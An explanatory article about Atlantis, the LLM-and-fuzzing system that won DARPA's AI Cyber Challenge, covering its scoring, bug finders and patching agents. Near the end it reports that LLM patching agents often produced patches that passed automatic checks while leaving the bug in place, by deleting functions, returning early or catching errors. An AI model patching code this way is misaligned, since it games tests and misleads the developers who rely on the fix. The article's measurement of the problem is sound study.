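# Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system in the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

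## What was the contest, and what did Atlantis win?

Atlantis is a program that finds security flaws in open-source software, proves they are real and repairs them without human help. Security researchers call this kind of program a cyber reasoning system (CRS). Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC). DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Atlantis won the final in August 2025 with 392.76 points, while the runner-up scored 219.35.

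Atlantis combines program analysis with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Security researchers have developed program analysis over decades, and it includes automatically testing a program on huge numbers of inputs. An earlier DARPA contest for autonomous systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, used simplified programs written for an artificial computer architecture. According to *ATLANTIS*, the team's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), AIxCC moved the problem to real open-source software and put LLMs at the centre.

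### The contest

Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. The finalists had three unscored exhibition rounds before the scored round began on 26 June 2025, when the organisers cut off each team's access to its own machines. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of all seven finalists, puts the scored run at about 143 hours. During that time, the systems had to receive tasks, divide up their resources and recover from failures on their own. Members of Team Atlanta led the study, with co-authors from the organisers and two rival teams.

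Each team had $85,000 of computing on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 of credit for commercial LLMs. Submissions made after a system exhausted either budget did not count towards its score. Systems could use the internet only to reach the competition's own servers, the approved LLMs and whatever a project needed to build and run. Up to eight tasks could be open at once.

The tasks came from widely used C and Java projects, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and the PDF library PDFBox. The projects ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in most of them. They wrote most of these bugs by hand, modelling them on historical ones, so that an LLM could not simply recall the answer from its training data. Teams could also score by finding 0-days, real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, and in eight of the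 scored tasks these were the only vulnerabilities to find.

### One bug, from discovery to submission

An invented example shows what a finalist had to do. A C library reads a simple picture format in which each file's header states how many colours its palette has. The library sets aside room for 256 colours and rejects any file that declares more, until a developer tidying the code deletes the check. From then on, a file that declares 5,000 colours makes the library write past the end of its memory buffer, and an attacker who sends such a picture may be able to take control of the program that opens it.

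The organisers could set this bug as a challenge in two ways. In full mode, a CRS receives the whole codebase and searches all of it. In delta mode, it also receives a code change, here the developer's edit, and scores only for bugs that the change introduces or exposes. The faulty code can be older than the change, as long as nobody could trigger the crash before the change was made.

A library runs only when another program calls it, so the CRS needs a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the picture reader. The organisers supplied harnesses in the style of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously testing open-source projects. The CRS can then fuzz the library, which means running it on a very large number of generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzzer usually starts from seeds, in this case a few valid pictures, and alters them at random. It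 adds the variants that reach new parts of the code to its collection, the corpus.

Eventually one variant declares too many colours. The resulting out-of-bounds write may do no visible damage at first, since it only overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer, so the CRS builds the library with a sanitizer, extra checking code that stops the program at the first out-of-bounds access. The picture file that triggers the crash is a proof of vulnerability, or PoV. The CRS submits the file's bytes with the names of the harness and the sanitizer, and the organisers run it again to confirm the crash.

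The CRS then writes a patch, a change to the source code that restores the missing check. The patch has to apply cleanly, build, and pass the project's functional tests, and it may not change the harness or the tests. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also required it to withstand every PoV for the same bug, including those from rival teams and the organisers. A patch that blocked only files with exactly 5,000 colours would fail if another team's PoV declared 6,000.

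Meanwhile, the organisers may send a report in SARIF, a standard format for warnings from static-analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The report might list a buffer overflow at a specific line in the palette function. It comes without a PoV and may be wrong. The CRS must answer "correct" or "incorrect" and give a reason. Zhang and colleagues count 13 such reports in the final, five of them false.

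Last, the CRS can submit a bundle, which marks a PoV, a patch and a SARIF report, or any two of these, as concerning the same bug.

### The score

A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges, and DARPA's guide defines each of those as

$$\text{challenge score} = AM \times (\text{discovery} + \text{repair} + \text{SARIF} + \text{bundles})$$

where $AM$ is the accuracy multiplier. A PoV earns up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a correct verdict on a SARIF report up to 1. All three lose value with time, according to the factor

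$$\tau = 0.5 + \frac{\text{time remaining}}{2 \times \text{total time}}$$

so that an immediate submission earns everything and a last-minute one earns half. The final allowed 6 hours for a delta task and 12 for a full one. For a SARIF report the clock starts when the report arrives.

A bundle that links a PoV and a patch earns a bonus of half their combined value. Including the right SARIF report adds 3 points, for a maximum of 7. If any link is wrong, the bundle's value becomes negative. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to 7, but under DARPA's formula the SARIF bonus falls to zero when a link is wrong, which would make the worst case −4.

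Suppose the picture library is a delta task. The CRS submits its PoV after one hour, for 1.83 points, and the patch half an hour later, for 5.25. A SARIF report arrives after two hours, and the CRS assesses it correctly an hour later, for 0.875. The bundle of all three adds 6.54. The total is 14.5 points out of a possible 16. A system that found the bug just as fast but never patched it and ignored the report would score 1.83 points.

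The multiplier then takes account of wrong submissions. If $r$ is the share of accurate submissions among those that count for that challenge,

$$AM = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

Because of the fourth power, the rule penalises a team only slightly unless many of its submissions are wrong. A team loses 0.01 per cent of its score at 90 per cent accuracy, 6 per cent at 50 per cent accuracy and 13 per cent at 40 per cent accuracy. In the example, all four submissions were right, so $r = 1$. Four more patches, all useless, would halve $r$ and cut the score from 14.5 to 13.6.

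A PoV counts as inaccurate if it does not crash the program, and a patch counts as inaccurate if it fixes nothing or repeats another patch. A second working PoV for the same bug carries no penalty. A patch that builds but fails the functional tests also carries none, because DARPA reasoned that human developers also revise their patches after a failed test.

### The result

The final standings below come from Kim and colleagues. The four middle columns show points before the multiplier, and the lost points column shows their sum minus the final score.

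| Team | Final score | Discovery | Repair | SARIF | Bundles | Points lost to inaccuracy | Accurate submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | 79.71 | 171.10 | 5.99 | 136.38 | 0.42 | 91.27% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | 52.49 | 101.21 | 1.00 | 65.29 | 0.64 | 89.33% |
| Theori | 210.68 | 58.12 | 110.34 | 4.97 | 53.57 | 16.32 | 44.44% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | 54.81 | 77.60 | 6.52 | 28.28 | 13.51 | 53.77% |
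| Shellphish | 135.89 | 47.94 | 54.31 | 8.47 | 25.29 | 0.12 | 94.83% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | 70.37 | 14.22 | 9.80 | 10.97 | 0.33 | 89.23% |
| Lacrosse | 9.59 | 1.68 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 1.14 | 42.86% |

Atlantis scored 79 per cent more than Trail of Bits. Before the small deduction it had 393.18 points, of which 43.5 per cent came from repair, 34.7 per cent from bundles, 20.3 per cent from discovery and 1.5 per cent from SARIF verdicts. The repair and bundle scores, together 78 per cent of the total, are linked because nearly all of Atlantis's bundles contained a patch, and a bundle's value rises with the value of its patch. For a bug with no SARIF report, a PoV alone earns at most 2 points, while a PoV, a patch and the bundle linking them earn 12.

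42-b3yond-6ug, which placed sixth, came within ten points of Atlantis on discovery but finished 288 points behind overall, mostly because it scored so little for patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low patch score mainly to a bug in the team's submission code.

Atlantis was also quick. Zhang and colleagues count 43 scoring PoVs, all accurate, which works out at 1.85 points each out of a possible 2. That average implies that a typical PoV was submitted with about 85 per cent of the time remaining. Of 37 counted patches, 31 were accurate, and they earned about 5.5 points each out of 6.

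Three teams did better than Atlantis on SARIF reports. Shellphish had the highest rate of accurate submissions in the table, although DARPA's announcement of the result, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), credits Team Atlanta with the highest rate.

Atlantis lost only 0.42 points, but that is more than its overall accuracy would suggest. In a blog post after the final, Team Atlanta put 91.27 per cent into the formula and got a multiplier of 0.9999, which would have taken away about 0.02 points. The formula applies to each challenge separately, though, and the errors were not evenly spread. Mistakes concentrated in a few challenges lose more points than the same number spread across all of them.

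### How many bugs were there?

Published counts of the challenge projects in the final differ. Kim and colleagues count 55: 33 in delta mode, 17 in full mode and 5 that came without a harness and did not score. Zhang and colleagues count 53, with 32 in delta mode and 16 in full mode, for a total of 48 scored projects. Their count is probably better, because they had the organisers' competition database.

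DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave the number of planted vulnerabilities as 70, and Kim and colleagues used that figure when they credited Atlantis with 43 of 70. After the event, DARPA corrected the number to 63, which Zhang and colleagues also use. The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent).

DARPA uses the number 43 for the planted bugs that at least one of the seven teams patched, while Team Atlanta's report uses it for the bugs that Atlantis itself found. Correcting the team's fraction to 43 of 63 would be unsafe, because some of Atlantis's 43 bugs may not be among the 63. For every team, the number of bugs listed as found in Kim and colleagues' table equals the number of accurate PoVs in Zhang and colleagues' data, and a PoV for a real, unplanted bug could also score.

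The count of real bugs has also changed. In August 2025 DARPA reported 18 across all the teams, 6 in C projects and 12 in Java. Team Atlanta said it had found three in C projects and three in Java, but its count included a flaw in the database engine SQLite that Atlantis had found at the semifinal. Zhang and colleagues now count 25 real bugs in 10 projects, and the systems also patched 12 of them.

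### The prize and the code

Team Atlanta won $4 million for first place in the final. Trail of Bits received $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Team Atlanta had already won $2 million at the semifinal, where Atlantis found and repaired the SQLite bug. The team gave $2 million, half of its final prize, to SSLab, a Georgia Tech laboratory, to fund scholarships, research on autonomous security systems, and running Atlantis continuously on open-source projects.

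The rules required every finalist to publish its system, and AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* links to all seven, including the semifinal and final versions of Atlantis. However, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the released Atlantis needed more than 20 Azure virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and that it could not work on a new project without the competition's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down after the final.

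To get around this, Chin and colleagues, most of them from Team Atlanta, wrote OSS-CRS, a framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on a single ordinary machine. The user names a target project and writes one configuration file, which limits each system's processor cores, memory and LLM spending. The framework then builds the systems, compiles the target and starts the search, and it passes seeds, PoVs and patches between systems if more than one is running. It accepts projects in the OSS-Fuzz format, of which there are over a thousand.

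Atlantis was the first system they ported to OSS-CRS. In March 2026 they reported that the ported version had found 10 previously unknown bugs in 8 projects, three of them of high severity. When Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented the work at the security conference WOOT in August, the count was down to 7 bugs in 6 projects, one of high severity. By then the framework included components from every finalist's system. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, took on OSS-CRS in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources* (2026). OSS-CRS is a "sandbox" project there, the entry level for young software.

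## How does Atlantis find vulnerabilities?

Atlantis contains three bug finders. Atlantis-C works on C and C++ projects, Atlantis-Java on Java projects, and Atlantis-Multilang on both, so every challenge project gets two of them. Different groups within Team Atlanta built them using different strategies, so that one could keep working where another broke.

When a challenge project arrives, Atlantis starts a separate manager program for it. The manager compiles the code, locates the harnesses and sets a budget based on the money left and the number of projects still to come. Apart from a small reserve for SARIF reports, 25 per cent of the project's LLM money goes to patching and 37.5 per cent to each of the two bug finders. Each finder has its own LLM spending cap, so neither can use up the other's credit. The manager also sets aside machines for patching and other fixed tasks, then splits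 the remaining computing power equally between the finders. Unspent money goes to later projects.

The finders share little besides seeds. Atlantis-C recompiles the target with a lot of extra code to speed up fuzzing and give the fuzzer more information, but these changes sometimes break the build. Atlantis-Multilang mostly avoids such changes and keeps running if Atlantis-C fails on a project. A failure on one project also doesn't affect the managers of the others. This separation duplicates some work because both finders fuzz the same harnesses.

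Team Atlanta distinguishes three grades of LLM use, according to how far a component relies on the model's judgement:

- An "LLM-augmented" component is a conventional tool that gets help from a model where it struggles. Atlantis-C has a mutator that calls an LLM only when a fuzzer seems to be stuck.
- An "LLM-opinionated" component treats the model's answer as a hint. Testlang, in Atlantis-Multilang, is an LLM's description of the input format. A wrong description wastes time but cannot create a false bug, since an input still has to crash the program.
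- An "LLM-driven" component leaves the search to LLM agents, which are models running in a loop with tools such as code search. The main example is MLLA, also in Atlantis-Multilang.

### Atlantis-C

Atlantis-C builds each harness for three fuzzing engines. The team's own fuzzer, built with the LibAFL toolkit, is the fastest but least stable. AFL++, a widely used open-source fuzzer, is more stable. libFuzzer is the slowest, but it rarely fails because it is the default engine of OSS-Fuzz and the organisers had tested their projects with it. If the LibAFL fuzzer aborts more than ten times in one scheduling period, Atlantis-C switches that harness to AFL++, then to libFuzzer if AFL++ also fails.

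A scheduling period normally lasts 20 minutes. At the start of each one, Atlantis-C assigns every machine a harness and an engine, choosing at random but favouring the more promising harnesses. Short periods let it adjust these assignments soon after a SARIF report arrives or a harness proves unable to reach the relevant code.

For delta tasks, Atlantis-C quickly checks whether each harness can reach the code change. It compiles the harness before and after the change, with settings that make the compiler remove code that can never run. If the two programs are identical, the harness cannot reach the change, and Atlantis-C drops it. More thorough analyses run alongside the fuzzing because they are slow and sometimes wrong. In the team's tests, one took several hours on SQLite, and on curl the analysis wrongly ruled out a harness that could reach the code.

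Fuzzers also need good seeds. Before the contest, the team collected inputs from more than 400 open-source projects and sorted them into 90 categories, such as SQL queries and HTML documents. An LLM reads the harness and picks the categories that fit it.

A component called DeepGenerator makes more seeds. Its LLM agents work out the input format from the harness and the surrounding code, then write Python scripts that produce inputs in that format. Atlantis runs the scripts repeatedly, so a few LLM calls can yield a very large number of inputs. Another agent rewrites scripts that reach little code or produce many errors. Zhang and colleagues found that six of the seven finalists in the contest used LLMs to generate seeds, and that all six had the models write scripts rather than the inputs themselves.

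DeepGenerator also supplies starting seeds for Atlantis-Java. Kim and colleagues compared ten-minute fuzzing sessions with and without these seeds. With them, coverage, the amount of code that the inputs reach, rose by more than 40 per cent in over a fifth of the projects, and by 2,952 per cent in the most extreme case. The gain in a contest task could be much smaller, because a fuzzer without the seeds may catch up over several hours.

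If a fuzzer finds no new seeds for two minutes, the LLM-augmented mutator takes a recent seed and records how the program handles it, including which functions run and what values their variables hold. The LLM uses this record to propose variations of the seed that might lead the program to take a different branch.

Atlantis-C also has a directed fuzzer, Bullseye, which prioritises inputs that get closer to a target in the code. In a full task, the target is the line named in a SARIF report. In a delta task, an LLM picks one line from each changed section. Before fuzzing starts, Bullseye calculates how close each part of the program is to the target. It also marks landmarks across the program and counts how many each input passes. It creates more mutations of inputs that get close to the target or pass many landmarks. Bullseye uses landmarks because a fuzzer guided only by distance tends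 to get stuck on one route, and some bugs appear only when the program reaches the target by another.

Kim and colleagues compared Bullseye with AFL++ on 11 targets from the preparation rounds, giving each fuzzer five nine-hour runs per target. Bullseye reached the crash faster on 7 of the 11 and found more unique crashes on 9. The clearest difference was on a target in the image library libtiff, where Bullseye triggered the crash in four of five runs and AFL++ in none. Several of the other differences were small, and five runs are few for a random process. Bullseye is a directed fuzzer and AFL++ is not, so the test does not show whether Bullseye beats other directed fuzzers.

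### Atlantis-Java

Many Java vulnerabilities occur when a program passes attacker-controlled data to a sensitive function, such as one that runs a system command or opens a file. The call to that function is known as a sink. To prove the bug, a fuzzer has to reach the sink and then exploit it, which can be quite different problems.

The team's example comes from the semifinal, where the organisers planted a back door in Jenkins, a server that automates software builds. The back door runs a system command, but only if a web request contains a particular header whose value has the right cryptographic hash. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random has almost no chance of passing this check, because a value that is nearly right produces a completely different hash. Even if an input passes, Jazzer, the Java fuzzer used in the contest, reports a command injection only if the program tries to run one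 specific marker command.

The usual rule of keeping inputs that reach new code does little to help exploit a sink once an input has reached it. Atlantis-Java therefore saves every input that reaches a sink, to use as a starting point for an exploit.

Atlantis first lists the project's sinks, which may number in the hundreds or thousands. It then removes those whose arguments an attacker can't control, such as arguments fixed in the code. In 95 per cent of the team's test cases, this left fewer than 100 sinks. A directed version of Jazzer then tries to reach up to 15 sinks at a time, spending twice as long on those connected to a code change or a SARIF report.

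Kim and colleagues measured how often fuzzing reaches a bug's sink without triggering the bug. They tested 42 bugs from their own benchmark, using eight hours and more than 100 processor cores per harness. Fuzzing reached the sink for 31 bugs but triggered only 15 of them. For 9 of the other 16, the exploit had to meet complicated conditions, such as a document having to pass several checks at once. For 4 more, so many inputs reached the sink that the fuzzer did not concentrate on the useful ones.

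The team built an LLM component, ExpKit, for these cases. ExpKit takes an input that reached a sink and gives the model a printout of the input's bytes, the chain of function calls that led to the sink, the source files involved and a description of the vulnerability type. The model writes a new input, and a short round of fuzzing follows in case that input is nearly right. ExpKit triggered 13 of the 16 remaining bugs, 6 of them with a single query to OpenAI's o1-preview. Plain fuzzing and ExpKit together triggered 28 of 42 bugs. The team studied those 16 failures when designing ExpKit, so its success rate on unfamiliar bugs may be lower.

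Another component finds a chain of calls from the harness to the sink, without waiting for a fuzzer to reach it, and shows an LLM only the code along that chain. This suits the Jenkins back door, because the value that the program hashes for comparison appears in the source code, where the model can read it. The component then runs the input the model writes under a debugger and scores its progress. On a path with four locations, an input that gets as far as the second scores 0.4, one that reaches the sink without triggering the bug scores 0.8, and a working PoV scores 1. The next request to the model includes where its last attempt went wrong. The component tries only the shortest path to each sink, and sometimes the bug cannot occur on that path.

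Atlantis-Java also uses concolic execution, which runs the program on a real input while recording each branch condition as a formula. If the program reads a byte with the value 42 and tests whether it exceeds 100, a solver looks for a value that does, such as 120, to use in the next input. Existing Java tools either supported only old versions of the language or failed on large programs, so the team wrote its own. After an hour of ordinary fuzzing on the Apache Commons Imaging library, adding this tool increased the number of covered branches by about 9.5 per cent. According to Zhang and colleagues, no other finalist used concolic execution.

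### Atlantis-Multilang

Atlantis-Multilang has six input generators that feed a shared pool of seeds. The team designed them to rely on LLMs to different degrees, so that some would keep running if the credit ran out or a model provider went down.

The simplest uses no LLM at all: it runs the harness with the fuzzer it came with, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java.

The hybrid fuzzer adds concolic execution for C projects. It builds on SymCC, which failed to compile 161 of 411 OSS-Fuzz projects before the team's repairs and 2 afterward. SymCC loses track of the input when data passes through a library function it has no model for. Before the contest, the team had an LLM write models of such functions and added 13 of them to the fuzzer. Many of the LLM's models were wrong and had to be corrected by hand, so the team did not let it write more during the contest.

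The dictionary generator makes light use of LLMs. A fuzzing dictionary is a list of values, such as the keywords of a file format, that a fuzzer inserts into its inputs. Fuzzers usually use one list for the whole program. In Atlantis, an LLM reads a single function and suggests values for it, and the fuzzer uses them only on inputs that reach that function. When the LLM lists the values that a function compares its input with, Atlantis repeats the query several times and keeps only the values that appear in every answer, which removes some that the model made up.

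Testlang goes further by describing the structure of the whole input. For the picture library in the earlier example, a Testlang description would specify that the header contains the number of colours and that a table of that many colours follows. A fuzzer that changes only one of these at random usually produces a broken file, but Testlang can change both together. It can also break the rules on purpose, for instance by declaring a number outside the normal range. For features that are hard to describe this way, such as compression or checksums, the LLM adds a short Python program.

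The LLM writes the description step by step, requesting more source code as needed. It also predicts which lines of the program the resulting inputs should reach. Atlantis runs the inputs, compares the prediction with the lines they actually reached, and returns the result to the LLM, which revises the description again.

The two remaining generators are versions of MLLA, short for Multilang-LLM-Agent. The standalone version uses one agent, which reads the harness and writes a script that produces varied inputs. It doesn't analyze the project more deeply, so it can supply seeds early. The full version uses LLMs more than any other generator and targets specific bugs.

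### How MLLA works

In full MLLA, one agent first reads the harness and picks out the functions that receive the fuzzer's data. In the picture library, these would include the function that opens a file. Another agent follows the calls from there, one function at a time, and flags any that do something risky, such as copying the palette into a fixed-size buffer. LLMs sometimes invent functions or confuse two with the same name, so a separate agent looks up each function in the code with conventional search tools.

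An agent then decides which of the flagged functions contain real bugs. It takes the chain of calls from the harness to the risky operation, adds other functions that affect the data, and removes those that look irrelevant. If it judges the code vulnerable, it records the conditions for reaching the bug. In the example, the file might need a valid signature and a palette. The resulting bug candidate includes a type, a location and a list of key lines that an input has to execute.

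Three agents then write inputs for the candidate, all in the form of Python scripts:

- BlobGen writes a script for a single input, checks which of the key conditions that input met, and revises the script up to four times.
- Generator writes a script that makes random choices and so produces many related inputs. One attempt by an LLM often misses, but one of 20 variations may succeed.
- Mutator writes a script that alters existing seeds. It considers only the step from one function to the next, which helps when the full chain of calls is too long for the model to process at once.

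Kim and colleagues tested this stage on a version of Jenkins with a separate harness for each of 11 vulnerability types, running each harness ten times. Claude 4 succeeded in 36 of the 110 runs with an earlier version of the instructions. After the team added better descriptions of the vulnerability types and advice on triggering them, it succeeded in 95, and the cost of the test fell from $8.05 to $3.99. Five types went from no successes to ten out of ten (the report's text says six, but its table shows five). Claude 3.7 improved from 49 to 89, and Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini reached 92 and 93 with the new instructions. The instructions therefore mattered much more than the choice among these four models. The test was easier than a contest task because the code was tailored to these vulnerability types and each type had its own harness.

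MLLA's bug candidates also affect the ordinary fuzzing in Atlantis-Multilang. Seeds that execute more of the key lines get higher scores, and the fuzzer chooses its next seed as follows:

- 50 per cent of the time it draws from all seeds, favouring those with higher scores.
- 25 per cent of the time it picks at random among seeds that have reached at least one key line.
- 25 per cent of the time it picks any seed at random.

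The random choices protect against MLLA's mistakes. If a bug candidate is false, a fuzzer that followed only the scores would spend its time on the wrong part of the program. Scores also favour candidates with long lists of key lines, whether or not they are the most promising.

### Real bugs

Kim and colleagues describe four 0-days that the team found with Atlantis, three in SQLite and one in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for compressed files.

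| Project | Type | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, text search | Read past the end of an array | The code does not check that a setting has a value before reading it |
| SQLite, LSM1 storage extension | Use of freed memory | The code keeps a pointer to old data after the memory has gone back to the system |
| SQLite, LSM1 storage extension | Access to invalid memory | The code can mistake one file for two databases, and closing one cuts off data that the other still uses |
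| Commons Compress | Write outside an array | A table used in decompression can contain a loop, which the code follows without end |

The use of freed memory is probably the most serious, because an attacker could exploit it to read parts of the program's memory. The text-search bug only crashes SQLite. In Commons Compress, Java blocks the invalid write and raises an error, so the immediate harm is also a crash.

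These four bugs probably overlap only partly with the six real bugs that Team Atlanta counted in its blog post. The post names only one of the six, the SQLite bug from the semifinal, which matches the text-search bug in the table. The other five came from the final. The Commons Compress bug may be one of them, since that project was in the final. The two LSM1 bugs are probably additional, because SQLite is not on the list of the final's projects that Zhang and colleagues give. The team may have found them in preparation, since SQLite appeared in an exhibition round. If the Commons Compress bug is in both counts, Atlantis had found eight different real bugs by September 2025, and if it is not, nine.

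## How does Atlantis write patches and decide what to submit?

Suppose one of the bug finders has produced the picture file from the earlier example, which declares 5,000 colours and overruns a buffer made for 256. The bug finder passes the file to the project's manager program, which runs it again in a copy of the organisers' environment. Sanitizer errors, timeouts and running out of memory count as failures. In a delta task, the manager also runs the file on the code from before the change, and discards the file if the old code crashes too, because the bug is not new.

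Fuzzers tend to find the same bug many times. The manager therefore compares stack traces, which list the functions that were active when the program crashed, and drops a file if its trace matches an earlier one. A second picture with 6,000 colours would crash in the same palette function after the same series of calls, so the manager would drop it. For a new crash, the manager submits the PoV to the organisers and requests a patch from the patching system at the same time.

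Comparing stack traces doesn't catch every duplicate. If the library also reads palettes when it makes thumbnails, the same missing check can cause a crash with a different trace. The patching system therefore runs each new PoV on versions of the program that contain the system's earlier patches. If one of those patches stops the crash, the system treats the PoV as another case of the same bug and writes no new patch. This protects the score, because a second patch for the same bug counts as inaccurate.

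If the bug is new, LLM agents try to write a patch. Each agent builds the patched program, reruns the PoV and runs the project's tests if there are any. When an agent reports success, the patching system repeats the build and the PoV run. It also checks that the patch changes only source code and does not change the harness. The manager then tests the patch once more in its copy of the organisers' environment, submits it and bundles it with the PoV.

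### The eight agents

Atlantis had eight patching agents in the final. The team's report lists six that the team built, and the other two were open-source. Zhang and colleagues also count eight. The report's results tables show only seven because they leave out Eraser, which uses the team's own small model.

- **MultiRetrieval** is a single agent that looks up code, writes a patch, tests it and tries again, for up to ten tests. It runs on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o4-mini.
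- **Prism** divides the same work among three teams of agents, for analysis, patching and evaluation. The team built it because MultiRetrieval sometimes ran out of room in the model's context window. Each Prism team passes on only what the next one needs.
- **Martian** follows a fixed order, first locating the fault and then repairing it. It edits one function at a time, while the others edit whole files.
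- **Vincent**, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, works out the project's own rules before it writes a patch.
- **ClaudeLike** imitates Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Its main agent can hand searches to a second agent that may read files but not change them.
- **Aider** and **SWE-Agent** are the open-source agents. Aider makes small, direct edits and is there for easy bugs that the others overcomplicate. SWE-Agent works in many steps.

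A bug in the web server nginx shows why the team wanted Vincent. A request may contain only one "Prefer" header. When nginx received a second one, it released the memory that held the first but kept the pointer to it. If a third header arrived, nginx released the same memory again. The team's other agents kept writing patches that only cleared the pointer. A correct patch must also reject the request and return an error, as nginx does for other invalid headers. This convention isn't in the crash report, but Vincent's analysis of the code included it.

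Four machines run the agents in parallel, each working through its own list. The search stops at the first patch that passes the checks. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the patching system, explains the order of the lists. Some agents were quick but often "fixed" a crash by deleting a function or returning from it early, so the team put the more reliable agents first. The team also arranged the lists so that agents running at the same time used different LLM providers, because each provider limits requests per minute.

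Kim and colleagues give two reasons for taking the first passing patch: early patches score more, and a system that waits for several answers can stall if one never comes. The first reason is weak because waiting ten minutes in a delta task loses only about 0.12 points, counting both the patch and its bundle, while a wrong patch can forfeit about 9 points, roughly 5.5 for the patch and 3.7 for the bundle. Waiting that long for a second answer would therefore have been worthwhile if it raised the chance of a correct patch by as little as 2 percentage points.

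### How well the agents did

Kim and colleagues report three sets of results. The first uses 34 bugs from the third exhibition round, the second uses 22 bugs that the team planted in C projects after finishing the agents, and the third comes from logs of the final. The table shows how often each agent produced a patch that passed the automatic checks.

| Agent | Exhibition round | New bugs | Final |
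|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | 33 of 34 | 20 of 22 | 29 of 36 |
| Prism | 33 of 34 | 15 of 21 | 29 of 39 |
| Vincent | 34 of 34 | 17 of 22 | 27 of 37 |
| Martian | 30 of 34 | 6 of 22 | 20 of 41 |
| ClaudeLike | 27 of 34 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Aider | 18 of 34 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 8 |
| SWE-Agent | 17 of 34 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The exhibition-round scores are probably too high, because the team kept improving the agents after it had seen those bugs. Martian's fall from 30 of 34 to 6 of 22 fits that explanation. The last three agents scored low in the other two columns partly because they ran only when no earlier agent had ended the search. Most patches in the exhibition-round test took between 4 and 20 minutes and cost less than a dollar in LLM fees. Prism was the slowest and most expensive agent.

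Together the agents found passing patches for all 22 new bugs. MultiRetrieval missed two, but Aider, the simplest agent, fixed one of those, and Martian and ClaudeLike both fixed the other.

In the final, the ensemble produced passing patches for 42 bugs, while the best single agents managed 29. Kim and colleagues conclude from this that the ensemble was crucial, but the comparison overstates its advantage. MultiRetrieval was not run on every bug, and the logs are incomplete, so some of its patches may be missing from the count.

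Kim, Min and colleagues ran a fairer test on 92 planted bugs that the organisers released after the final. The ensemble produced passing patches for 84. MultiRetrieval and Prism each matched that when the researchers ran them five times and counted a bug as fixed if any run succeeded. With five runs each, the team's five main agents together reached 87. Running one good agent repeatedly was therefore almost as effective as running several different ones.

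The ensemble's main advantage in the contest may have been reliability, because other agents supplied patches when one failed. Martian failed on some projects because a code-navigation tool it depends on did not start, and MultiRetrieval sometimes hit a provider's request limit.

The same paper compares Atlantis with the patching parts of two rival systems. Trail of Bits' Buttercup patched 57 of the 92 bugs, and Theori's RoboDuck patched only 16. (The paper's table and introduction give these figures, but its discussion of the results swaps them.) RoboDuck's result probably understates its ability, since it produced 20 correct patches in the final. The researchers had to separate the patching code from the rest of each system, and they acknowledge that this may have broken something.

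### A small model that finds code

Eraser came out of an experiment after the semifinal. Aider's patches for a bug in nginx often failed to compile because it had not looked up the definitions of two data structures. Providing those definitions raised the number of patches that compiled from 5 in 20 attempts to 18 in 20.

The team trained a small model to choose which definitions to look up. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, which is much smaller than the commercial models Atlantis used. The model reads the crash report and lists functions or data types to look up. A program fetches their definitions, and the model can then request more, for up to four rounds in total. During training, GPT-4.1 then wrote a patch from the collected code.

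The team trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Each request earned a small reward if it was in the right format, and the last round earned a further reward that depended on whether GPT-4.1's patch compiled, stopped the crash and preserved the program's functions. The model made 12 attempts at each bug, and the training method, called GRPO, compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

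$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

If one attempt in 12 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.3 and each of the others about −0.3. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely. If all 12 earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing, which may be why training stalled for long stretches on the hardest bugs.

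Training covered only seven bugs, all in C projects. Kim and colleagues report that later versions of the model led to fewer patches that failed to compile, but they give no overall success rate. They trained on one bug at a time, and the model tended to lose what it had learned from earlier bugs. The nginx experiment is good evidence that the right definitions help, but the evidence that this model was good at finding them is much weaker. The published results don't show how many patches Eraser contributed in the final.

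### Why a patch that passes can be wrong

A PoV is a single input, so a patch that blocks only that input passes the test but leaves the bug in place. A patch that makes the library ignore palettes also passes, and if the project's tests never open a picture with a palette, they won't detect the lost feature.

One of Atlantis's own patches in the final went wrong in a similar way. A Java program used a library to read JSON, a common data format. Malformed input made the library reach outside an array and raise an error. The patch caught the error and returned an empty result, which stopped the crash but left the faulty parsing code unchanged.

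Zhang and colleagues measured how common such patches are. They gave Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a PoV for each of the 63 planted bugs in the final, and two experts reviewed every patch that passed the automatic checks. Claude Code produced passing patches for 53 bugs, of which 20 (38 per cent) were wrong. MultiRetrieval produced them for 57, of which 26 (46 per cent) were wrong. Some patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. Others blocked only one route to the bug or changed what the program did. In an image library, one patch stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours.

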